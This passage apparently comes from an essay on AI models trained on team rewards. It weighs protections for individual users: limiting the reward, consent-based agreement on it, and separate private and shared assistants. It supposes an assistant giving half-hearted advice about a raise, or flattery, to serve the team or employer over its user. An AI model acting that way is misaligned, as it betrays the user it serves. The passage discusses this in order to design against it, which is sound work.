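Recording only team totals protects individual members only partly. In a team of three, two members who know their own times can subtract them from the total to find the third's. Averaging over many teams protects people better, but it makes credit assignment harder because the developer can no longer connect a result with a particular reply. A developer could avoid continuous monitoring by using averages to test a finished assistant in a voluntary trial.

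### Three ways to protect the user

One answer to the loyalty objection is to limit the team reward. A developer could rule out advice that leaves the user worse off than a private assistant's advice would, however much the team gains. It could also exclude conversations about pay, complaints and resignation from training on team results, and never share them with the employer.

The limits depend on how well the system applies them, and it may not be able to tell whether someone who asks it to "tidy up my CV" is planning to leave. The privacy results also suggest that telling a model to keep a secret is not enough. Yang and colleagues recommend checking permissions outside the model, so that persuading the model can't change the result. Software can block access to a private conversation, but it can't easily detect half-hearted advice about a raise.

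Another answer is to let the team's members agree on the reward, including which results count, how much weight each person gets and which losses no one should have to accept. Yang and colleagues similarly argue that authority should come from a policy that people can inspect, based on factors such as consent and responsibility for a task, and that users should be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

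This would make the second premise false, at least formally. But employees may not feel free to reject a measure that their manager proposes, and a majority can vote for one that burdens a single colleague. In the weekly update example, the manager could use seniority to get the summary adopted even though the other two prefer the working notes. A secret vote and a minimum outcome for each member would help. Someone who joins later also needs a chance to object.

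The most practical protection may be to separate private and shared assistants. The private one would serve only the user, with a safeguard against flattery, while the shared one would learn from team results and see only what members chose to share. In the hiring experiment, private and shared facilitators improved decisions equally, so privacy need not make a group's decisions worse. But in all four simulated environments of *Worse Together*, giving every user a separate agent worked worse than using one common agent. The private assistant also wouldn't be private if the employer could read its logs.

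Even with separate assistants, the problem of the two reports returns if users ask their private assistants to write for colleagues. Work that colleagues depend on should therefore go through the shared assistant, at least for a final check. An objection to a plan is partly a matter for each assistant, because it may help the team but also expose the person who raises it. The user could develop the objection with the private assistant first, then decide whether to share it.
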